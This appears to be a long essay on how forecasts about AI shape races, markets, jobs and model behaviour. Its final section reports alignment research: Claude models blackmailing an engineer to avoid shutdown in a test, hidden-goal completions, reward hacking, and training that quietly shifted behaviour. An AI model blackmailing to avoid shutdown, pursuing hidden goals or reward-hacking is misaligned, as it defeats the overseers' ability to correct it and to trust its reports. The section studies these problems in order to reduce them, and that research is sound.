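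*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models two competing companies, but the size of the risk matters more in this model. If one company breaks a shared slower pace and detection takes time, that company gains a lasting lead before the other can respond. When the risk of disaster is low enough, the slower pace cannot last, however short the delay in detection. A credible warning might therefore help companies cooperate by convincing them that the risk is higher than they had thought.

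Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that one company can achieve little by slowing down alone. In an illustrative scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed the same limit on research, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from an assumed 75% to about 4%. If only one company followed the limit, its rivals would also slow down, but by less.

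Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they all published their findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. But the rival Ding describes speeds up because it learns just enough to suspect that it is behind. An earlier model, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. How openness affects a race may therefore depend on whether companies share the research itself or only signs of their progress.

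### Theorems and real companies

These theorems show what would happen if companies had the aims and knowledge that the models assume. They are not evidence that real companies behave this way, and most of the numbers in the examples are invented.

There is little evidence about real companies. Shortly after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. This could have been a response, but the programme had existed since February, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Even if it was a response, giving defenders better tools is different from speeding up research. Anthropic also published test scores alongside the warning, so competitors did not need to infer its progress from the warning itself.

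Ding's other example is clearer but did not involve a safety warning. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So at least one company has reacted quickly to signs of a rival's progress. To find out whether companies also treat safety warnings as signs of progress, researchers would need to compare what rivals did after a warning with what they had already planned to do.

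Company leaders describe a problem much like the one in these models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reported that executives and researchers were asking governments and rivals to restrain the whole field, because they did not think they could safely slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. These statements show that fear of AI has not been enough to make companies stop, but not that it made them go faster. Companies also give up little by asking for restraint that nobody has yet imposed.

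That month, six leading AI and chip companies committed to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But the accord does not limit the speed of development, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race, though the audits could still make development safer.

### How talk of a race could start one

If the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting military advantage, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon also gives every government a reason to build it before its adversaries do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

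*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of both an AI race and talk of one, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

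If American leaders announce that they must beat China to AGI, Chinese leaders who had other priorities may start to worry that the United States will use AGI to dominate them, and begin a large programme of their own. Americans could then cite that programme as proof that China was racing all along, much as whoever started the rumour in Merton's parable could cite the bank's failure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing now but think it may feel compelled to if the American claim of a race becomes widely accepted.

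However, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the race rhetoric reflected real changes, as companies competed for scarce researchers and China announced ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes an AI race as already well established in practice, but also warns that talk of a race discourages precautions and cooperation.

### Whether AGI warnings attracted the military

Some critics blame people who warn about AGI for governments' current interest in it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that these people gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests that this may partly explain why the Pentagon, under Pete Hegseth, was so aggressive when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and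 autonomous drones.

Forecasts of AGI influenced policy under President Biden. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials behind the October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. After ChatGPT's release that November, according to Transformer, many people in Washington adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for this recommendation "threadbare".

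But military and political competition over AI had other causes, some of them older. American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2019, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's requested budget for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI lobbied for more. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) points out that defence contractors and military purchasing offices benefit from talk of a Chinese victory, whether or not they believe in AGI.

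Trump administration officials who rejected AGI warnings still talked about a race but gave it a new goal, which suggests that the warnings were not the main cause of race talk. Sriram Krishnan, one of the administration's AI advisers, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". Trump's adviser David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology rather than Chinese.

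Marcus is probably right that forecasts of AGI made some officials more interested in AI, but he offers no way to measure how much. He also thought the warnings had oversold an unreliable technology. Since then, AI models have broken into real companies' systems, and armed forces could want that capability even without a forecast of AGI.

### What American and Chinese leaders have said

American leaders have talked openly about an AI race under both Biden and Trump. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every private conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China. That year, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style regulation (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and wrote in the plan that it is "imperative" for the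 United States and its allies to win (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). In September 2026, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

American policy has been less consistent. The administration relaxed its chip controls to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That fits the goal of spreading American technology much better than the goal of reaching AGI before China does.

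Chinese leaders have described different goals. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing towards AGI and that most of its influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for "global solidarity" in making AI safe and fair. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards AGI.

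Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies had far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, for example, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government had not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI programme would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), concludes that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

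As of spring 2026, the plans published in Beijing after 2025 showed little sign that American talk of a race to AGI was pushing China into one. The talk seems to have had more effect in the United States, where companies have used it to oppose regulation. In 2024, for example, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

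There is some evidence of an effect in China too. The American researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant complain that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it shows how talk of a race could weaken the Chinese officials and researchers most inclined to cooperate. However, in 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, which they would be less likely to do if each were simply becoming more alarmed by the other.

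The case that China is not racing also has weaknesses. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". Much of the evidence, including the study behind Transformer's article, comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors, so these sources are not fully independent.

### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a race before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, favoured high estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs then helped show that the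 Soviet Union was behind. In September 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers.

The forecast of 500 Soviet missiles was wrong, and it did not fulfil itself. But fear of a missile gap helped to justify a large American build-up, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its force during the 1960s and had caught up by about 1970. The American build-up was probably one reason, but Soviet leaders had others, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A forecast can thus intensify a race without coming true.

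In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases of groups exaggerating foreign threats when they had inside information and something to gain.

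The AI debate may be harder to settle than the missile debate. Analysts could count launch pads in a photograph, and a country needed years to build hundreds of missiles. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing or how good the software is. A government that already has the computers could quickly switch them to AGI research, so evidence that China was not racing in early 2026 may soon be out of date.

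## How AI forecasts affect investment, jobs and study choices

Investors, employers and students also act on forecasts about AI. Their choices affect how quickly the technology develops and how many people have the skills to work with or without it. Moore's law is the best-studied example of an industry organising itself around a forecast.

### How Moore's law became a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Flamm (2004) writes in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that no law of physics required this pace. Through the 1980s, chip companies seem to have kept to the schedule mainly because they expected their competitors to.

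A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many separate companies at about the same time. From 1992, American chipmakers and their suppliers coordinated this more formally by publishing joint "roadmaps" of what had to be ready and when. The 1994 roadmap kept the usual three years between generations. The next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap then planned for two years between generations.

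A shared forecast can speed up an industry. Suppose a chipmaker and a machine maker can each be ready in two years or in three. Each earns $10 million if both are ready in two years and $6 million if both take three. If only one is ready in two years, its equipment sits idle for a year and it earns $2 million, while the slower company still earns $6 million. Each company earns the most by matching the other's schedule, so either schedule can last (these are two fixed points). If both companies trust a forecast of two years, both will be ready in two years. A forecast of six months would not come true if nobody could build the machines in that time.

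Flamm doubts that anyone can tell how much of the speed-up came from the planning and how much from suppliers' belief that the cycle was about to accelerate. Competition from Korea and Taiwan was also growing. Companies did not always follow the roadmaps either. The 1999 edition called for a slower cycle, but the next generation still came after two years.

Moore's law also looks more accurate than it was. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that it was a series of different predictions, each replacing the last as the industry changed. Moore's graph left out chips from 1965 to 1968, which would have fallen below the line, because he wanted to show only the most complex chips that could be made economically. His 1975 revision relied on a memory technology that failed. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around that revision. *Driving Semiconductor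 Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's companies, says Moore used the law more deliberately, promoting it partly because Intel needed other companies to develop equipment on its schedule.

Belief in Moore's law could not remove physical and economic limits. HPCwire reports that the final international roadmap projected that the traditional shrinking of transistors would stop being economical in 2021. The same roadmap stated that Moore's law would continue, but this was possible only because the term had again taken on a broader meaning.

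### Forecasts that attract money to AI

AI investment has a similar coordination problem. A data centre needs chips, electricity and customers, and each supplier is more willing to expand if it expects the others to do the same. A widely believed forecast of powerful AI could therefore help create the computing capacity that such AI needs.

Unlike Moore's law, which gave engineers a quantity to aim for and a test every few years, "AGI by 2030" sets a date without an agreed measure of success. Such a forecast may attract a great deal of investment and still be wrong, because buying computing power and hiring researchers doesn't guarantee finding whatever is still missing. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) reported that in February 2026 investors were increasingly worried that companies such as Alphabet and Amazon would never earn back what they were spending on AI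 chips. Fears of an AI bubble were back in June, Edwards (2026) reported in Fortune. If investors lost confidence and cut funding, a forecast of slow progress could fulfil itself.

Frightening forecasts can attract money too. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models people who fear that AI will take their income. They cannot buy a share in all the businesses that would profit, so they buy publicly traded AI stocks as partial insurance, because the shares should rise if AI takes their jobs. This demand raises the price of AI stocks. If high share prices then make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, warnings about job losses could speed up the technology that threatens the jobs. That last step is conjecture, and the model does not establish how much of today's prices comes from fear rather than hope of profit.

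In the same model, people who cannot insure themselves may choose to block AI even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. So the same fear could bring AI companies both more money and more political opposition.

### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, and colleagues developed the essay with Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic disaster. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the preface, which describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction", intended to leave readers better prepared for unlikely but severe losses.

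*‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the story. Companies replace office workers with AI, and profits rise at first. But laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs by replacing more people with AI. Meanwhile, AI agents that constantly compare prices take business from delivery apps, travel websites and card networks. People who once had safe salaries struggle to pay their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak.

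The essay spread quickly, and on Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Dow Jones 1.7% and the Nasdaq 1.1%. Some companies' shares fell much more. The table combines figures and explanations from Choe, The Edge Singapore and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | What market reports linked it to |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's announcement that its AI can help modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers |
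| CrowdStrike (computer security) | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR (investment) | 8.9% | Trouble at software companies, and limits on withdrawals at Blue Owl, another investment firm |
| American Express | 7.2% | The essay, and fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | More than 6.5% | The essay, which used DoorDash as an example |
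| United Airlines | 5.2% | A snowstorm |

Commentators disagreed about how much the essay mattered. TheStreet's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called it the main reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the market dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work ...". The economist Paul Krugman, also cautious, compared the essay in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which alarmed listeners who were already anxious about the economy and the threat of war. Choe's report for the Associated Press explained the day's trading without mentioning Citrini.

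### Why nobody can isolate the essay's effect

President Trump announced a 15% tariff on imports the day before Citrini published its essay on Sunday 22 February. Markets could not react to either until Monday, so even minute-by-minute prices would not clearly separate their effects. Investors were also nervous about a possible American attack on Iran, and for weeks they had been selling shares of companies that AI might harm. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that such selling helped push the S&P 500 down 1.6% on 12 February.

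Economists usually study such cases by estimating an "abnormal return", the part of a price change that the wider market does not explain. Suppose American Express shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market. The market fell 1.0%, so we would expect the shares to fall 1.2%, and the other 6 percentage points of their 7.2% fall were abnormal. The essay probably caused some of that abnormal fall, but so did anything else that affected American Express that day.

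*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) measures abnormal returns around the COBOL announcement over several periods, including the three days from 23 to 25 February. The sample includes American Express as one of the financial companies that might benefit from cheaper ways to update old software. But those three days also include the first trading after Citrini's essay, which was bad news for American Express. An estimate for the company over that period would therefore combine two AI stories with opposite effects, which makes it hard to isolate either one.

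*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that such estimates are particularly unreliable when markets are volatile or when the timing of an event is related to market conditions. Both problems apply here, since investors were already worried about AI, which is probably why the essay spread so widely. The falls in the shares of DoorDash and card companies are the best evidence that the essay had some effect, because it discussed those businesses. The fall in the whole index is much weaker evidence.

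### Citadel's rebuttal and the predicted crisis

Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by Frank Flight, which *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes in detail. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. He also argued that a technology that can improve itself does not necessarily spread through the economy as quickly as it improves. Replacing office workers on the scale Citrini described, he argued, would take vastly more computing power, and the price of that power would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks.

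Flight's other objection was that money saved on wages does not disappear. Companies can invest it, pay it to shareholders or cut prices, which leaves customers with more to spend elsewhere. Total spending would collapse only if workers lost their income and the owners of capital spent almost none of their gains. Krugman agreed, except that he thought AI could cause a recession if the people and companies it harmed had large debts and had to cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Citrini's story includes mortgage and business defaults, but Krugman saw no evidence that the likely losers owed that much.

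The figures from early 2026 count against Citrini's claim that mass layoffs were already starting. They are much weaker evidence about 2028, because AI models have become far more capable since those figures came out. Even without a collapse in spending, workers could do badly for a long time. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause" in industrial Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

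A 1% fall in share prices did not fulfil the essay's scenario, in which the S&P 500 rises to nearly 8,000 by October 2026, about 17% above its close on 23 February, before crashing. For the essay to help cause the crisis it described, falling share prices would have to lead companies to lay people off, or make lenders refuse to refinance software companies that could otherwise have survived. Such a refusal would resemble a bank run. Blue Owl's limits on withdrawals show that some investors wanted their money back, but those limits came before the essay, and there is no good evidence that the essay caused any layoffs or defaults.

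Lasting effects on share prices are also hard to find. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found no reliable evidence that shares more sensitive to news about job losses, automation and AI's environmental harm earned different returns. But the test grouped these different worries together, so it could have missed an effect of job fears alone.

### From expected automation to fewer beginners

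Forecasts of automation could reduce the supply of skilled, experienced people several years later. Employers may hire and train fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, and students may avoid careers they expect to disappear.

Employers appear to act on their expectations of AI. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about a thousand executives in December 2025 and found that far more had cut jobs or slowed hiring in anticipation of AI than because of AI they were already using. But executives may find it easier to blame AI than to admit they hired too many people.

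In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. This could be because AI was already doing beginners' work, because employers expected it to, or both. Only the second cause would be an effect of forecasts, and employment figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

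### The fall in computing enrolment

Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data released on 29 October. It fell by 18% over two years, so the decline sped up. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general loss of interest in university does not explain the fall.

Business Standard reported these figures under the headline *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Students may be responding to jobs already lost to AI, to forecasts of future losses, or to a weak job market. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could have discouraged students even if nobody had mentioned AI. The number of new computer science majors at American research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2007,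 after the dot-com crash, when hardly anyone expected AI to replace programmers.

Some students may also have moved to related subjects such as data science, which official statistics can count separately. Enrolment in graduate computing programmes fell even more, by 27% in two years. But many graduate students in computing come from abroad, so tighter visa rules probably explain part of that fall.

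The enrolment figures show that fewer people are studying computing, but not how much forecasts contributed to the decline. Researchers could learn more by asking students who considered computing why they chose something else, and by comparing enrolment in subjects that face similar AI forecasts but have different job markets.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would be better than these doctors, who interpret medical scans, within five years, or perhaps ten. AI was improving quickly at recognising images at the time.

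Medical students took such forecasts seriously. In a survey of 322 Canadian medical students published in 2019, Bo Gong and colleagues found that 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. About a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had put them off. In a British survey of 484 students by Cherry Sit and colleagues (2020), 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

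These surveys recorded what students said, which may differ from what they later did. Their questions were about AI in general, so Hinton's remark may have had little effect on the answers. A loss of interest also reduces the number of new radiologists only if training places go unfilled. Hospitals and governments limit these places. If there are twice as many applicants as places, every place can still be filled after a sixth of the applicants drop out.

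Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. One reason for this demand is that radiologists do much besides reading scans, such as advising other doctors and talking to patients. Another is that faster and cheaper readings can lead doctors to order more scans.

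Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if AI had read every scan better than radiologists within five years, that would not have been enough reason for hospitals to stop training them, because reading scans is only part of their job.

The evidence does not support blaming Hinton's forecast for the shortage of radiologists, since demand for scans was growing anyway and the number of training places rose. If hospitals had taken his advice to stop training radiologists, the shortage would have been much worse and would have taken years to correct, because American radiologists train for about five years after medical school.

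### What a shortage of programmers would do

University computing courses can usually shrink more easily than radiology training, so students' fears may have a larger effect on the number of programmers than on the number of radiologists. In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman described a similar pattern among American engineers. High salaries attracted many students, who graduated together several years later and pushed salaries down. The lower salaries discouraged later students, and a shortage followed.

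Suppose employers would normally hire 100,000 new programmers in 2030, but forecasts of automation have reduced the number of graduates to 80,000. If AI replaces none of these jobs, employers will be 20,000 programmers short, and the students who stayed can demand higher pay. If AI replaces 20,000 jobs, every graduate can still find work. In that case, a forecast of mass unemployment among young programmers would have been self-defeating, even though it was right about the technology.

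The shortage could also make the forecast come true. Employers who cannot find programmers, or have to pay them much more, have a stronger reason to use AI instead, and may not resume hiring beginners after reorganising the work. Nobody can observe this yet, because students who chose another subject in autumn 2026 would not have graduated until about 2030. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to effects on jobs as they appear. Students have to choose a degree before those effects appear, so they depend on forecasts much more than governments do.

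## How written predictions about AI can shape the behaviour of AI models

Companies train language models on text from the internet, which includes forecasts, safety research, news and fiction about AI turning against people. A model might learn from this text that AIs deceive people or resist being shut down, and then do the same when a company deploys it as an assistant. The researcher Alex Turner called this *self-fulfilling misalignment* in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). If this happens, a warning could help cause the harm it describes, even if all the people who read it responded sensibly.

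### From text to behaviour

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. To predict a story well, it has to represent what the characters want and how they are likely to act. In *post-training*, the developer turns this predictor into an assistant by training it on good answers and rewarding certain behaviour, such as being helpful and harmless or solving mathematics and programming problems.

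*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as choosing and refining one character, the assistant, from the many that the model learned to imitate. The model soon learns that this character is an AI, so whatever it has picked up about AIs becomes relevant. In one test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. Because they supplied the idea of a secret goal themselves, the test doesn't show that the model was scheming, but it does show where the model gets its picture of a scheming AI.

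A model can also learn a behaviour from a description, without any examples to copy. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

### The experiment by Tice and colleagues

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, on different mixtures of text. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called *midtraining*, on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text.

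The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of the rest. They trained each of two more models on the ordinary text plus a different set of synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Other AI models had written these documents in forms such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. In one set, an AI behaved well in a high-stakes situation, and in the other it behaved badly. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

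The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. In one, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI chooses between building a successor loyal to its developers' goals and building one secretly loyal to its own. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to check whether the effect went beyond situations the model had trained on. They averaged the results over eight versions of each question, with the answers in both orders.

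The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column is for models that went through identical post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
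| Misaligned examples added in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned examples added in a short final stage | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. They worked just as well on the textbook questions, and most of the benefit remained after post-training.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them throughout training raised the score only from 45% to 51% on the article questions and did not raise it on the textbook questions. A model would score 50% by guessing at random or by always picking the first answer. The tendency to pick the first answer was strongest in the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance between training runs.

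After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Bad examples did lasting harm only when the researchers left them out until the later stages of training. Their timing seemed to matter more than their proportion of the text. A model that trained on them only during midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the text, gave 42% misaligned answers after post-training, compared with 43% for the model that trained on them in the short final stage, where they made up half of the text.

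### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, its 2025 model. Some copies were trained on 230,000 documents about good or bad AI behaviour, and one was trained on neither kind. All the copies then received the same reasoning post-training and no safety training. On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the copies scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller.

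The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, models behaved at least as well with either kind of document as with none. When the models carried out tasks, such as impossible programming problems that could lead them to cheat, neither kind made a significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that even the bad examples may have helped the model learn good behaviour later by making misalignment a clearer concept.

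Anthropic has had better results with its own documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on these documents and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training with rewards.

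The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for Claude's values, while OpenAI's described how various AIs behaved in particular situations. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out such rewards. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that documents about Gemini 3 Flash's good traits helped on most safety tests, but that the team spent weeks on versions that failed or made the model less capable.

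Even when such documents work, a small amount of later training can undo the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models with up to 110 billion parameters assign crews to voyages in an invented shipping office. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair charter, then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter later conflicted with the cheapest option, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when 164 of the practice examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

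The same fragility could also make bad influences easier to remove. A model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 examples favouring the charter cut this to 46%. But developers can only correct a behaviour this way if they know about it.

### Fiction, research and news

These experiments do not show how much each kind of writing contributes. Tice and colleagues filtered out fiction, research and news together, and their synthetic documents imitated all three.

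The evidence on fiction is mixed. Tice and colleagues also tried adding classic stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. One reason may be that most of a novel is about other things. Another may be that the decision documents closely resembled the test questions. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that this resemblance explained much of the main result. Anthropic's stories, however, worked on tests that did not resemble them, perhaps because they described the AI's reasons and state of mind, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features mattered.

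According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it was falling back on a general idea of how AIs behave. The success of the positive stories also fits this explanation, but such stories could reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause. A more direct test would compare Claude with a model trained without the stories about evil AI.

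The clearest evidence on how factual writing affects models is an Anthropic experiment by Hu and colleagues (2025), described in AI Futures Project's *Against misalignment as self fulfilling*. The researchers trained one version of Claude on fake articles reporting that Claude often *reward-hacks*, meaning that it cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task, and another version on articles reporting that it never does. The first version cheated more, but the difference shrank sharply after any post-training that addressed the model's behaviour.

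None of these experiments tested forecasts specifically. Detailed scenarios are probably a bigger concern than bare probabilities, because a description of how an AI deceives its developers gives a model much more to imitate than a statement that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

### Would training rewards produce the behaviour anyway?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks post-training matters much more than pretraining. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet do not share. The group expects dangerous behaviour to come mainly from rewards for completing difficult tasks. A model can finish almost any task more easily if it has more resources and isn't shut down, so it could learn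 to seek power without training on a story about it.

Some of the evidence supports this view. OpenAI found that further training with rewards changed behaviour in its realistic tests more than the documents did. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding good traits in realistic situations improved behaviour on dozens of other tests. OLMo-2, an existing model about the same size as those Tice and colleagues trained, gave misaligned answers only 8% of the time under the same instruction. Good post-training may therefore achieve as much as special pretraining, at least on these questions.

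But rewards do not seem to explain the blackmail. If Anthropic's training had been accidentally rewarding it, more of that training should have made it more common, but it became rarer. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it had to act on its own using tools. So pretraining text may matter most in situations that post-training does not cover.

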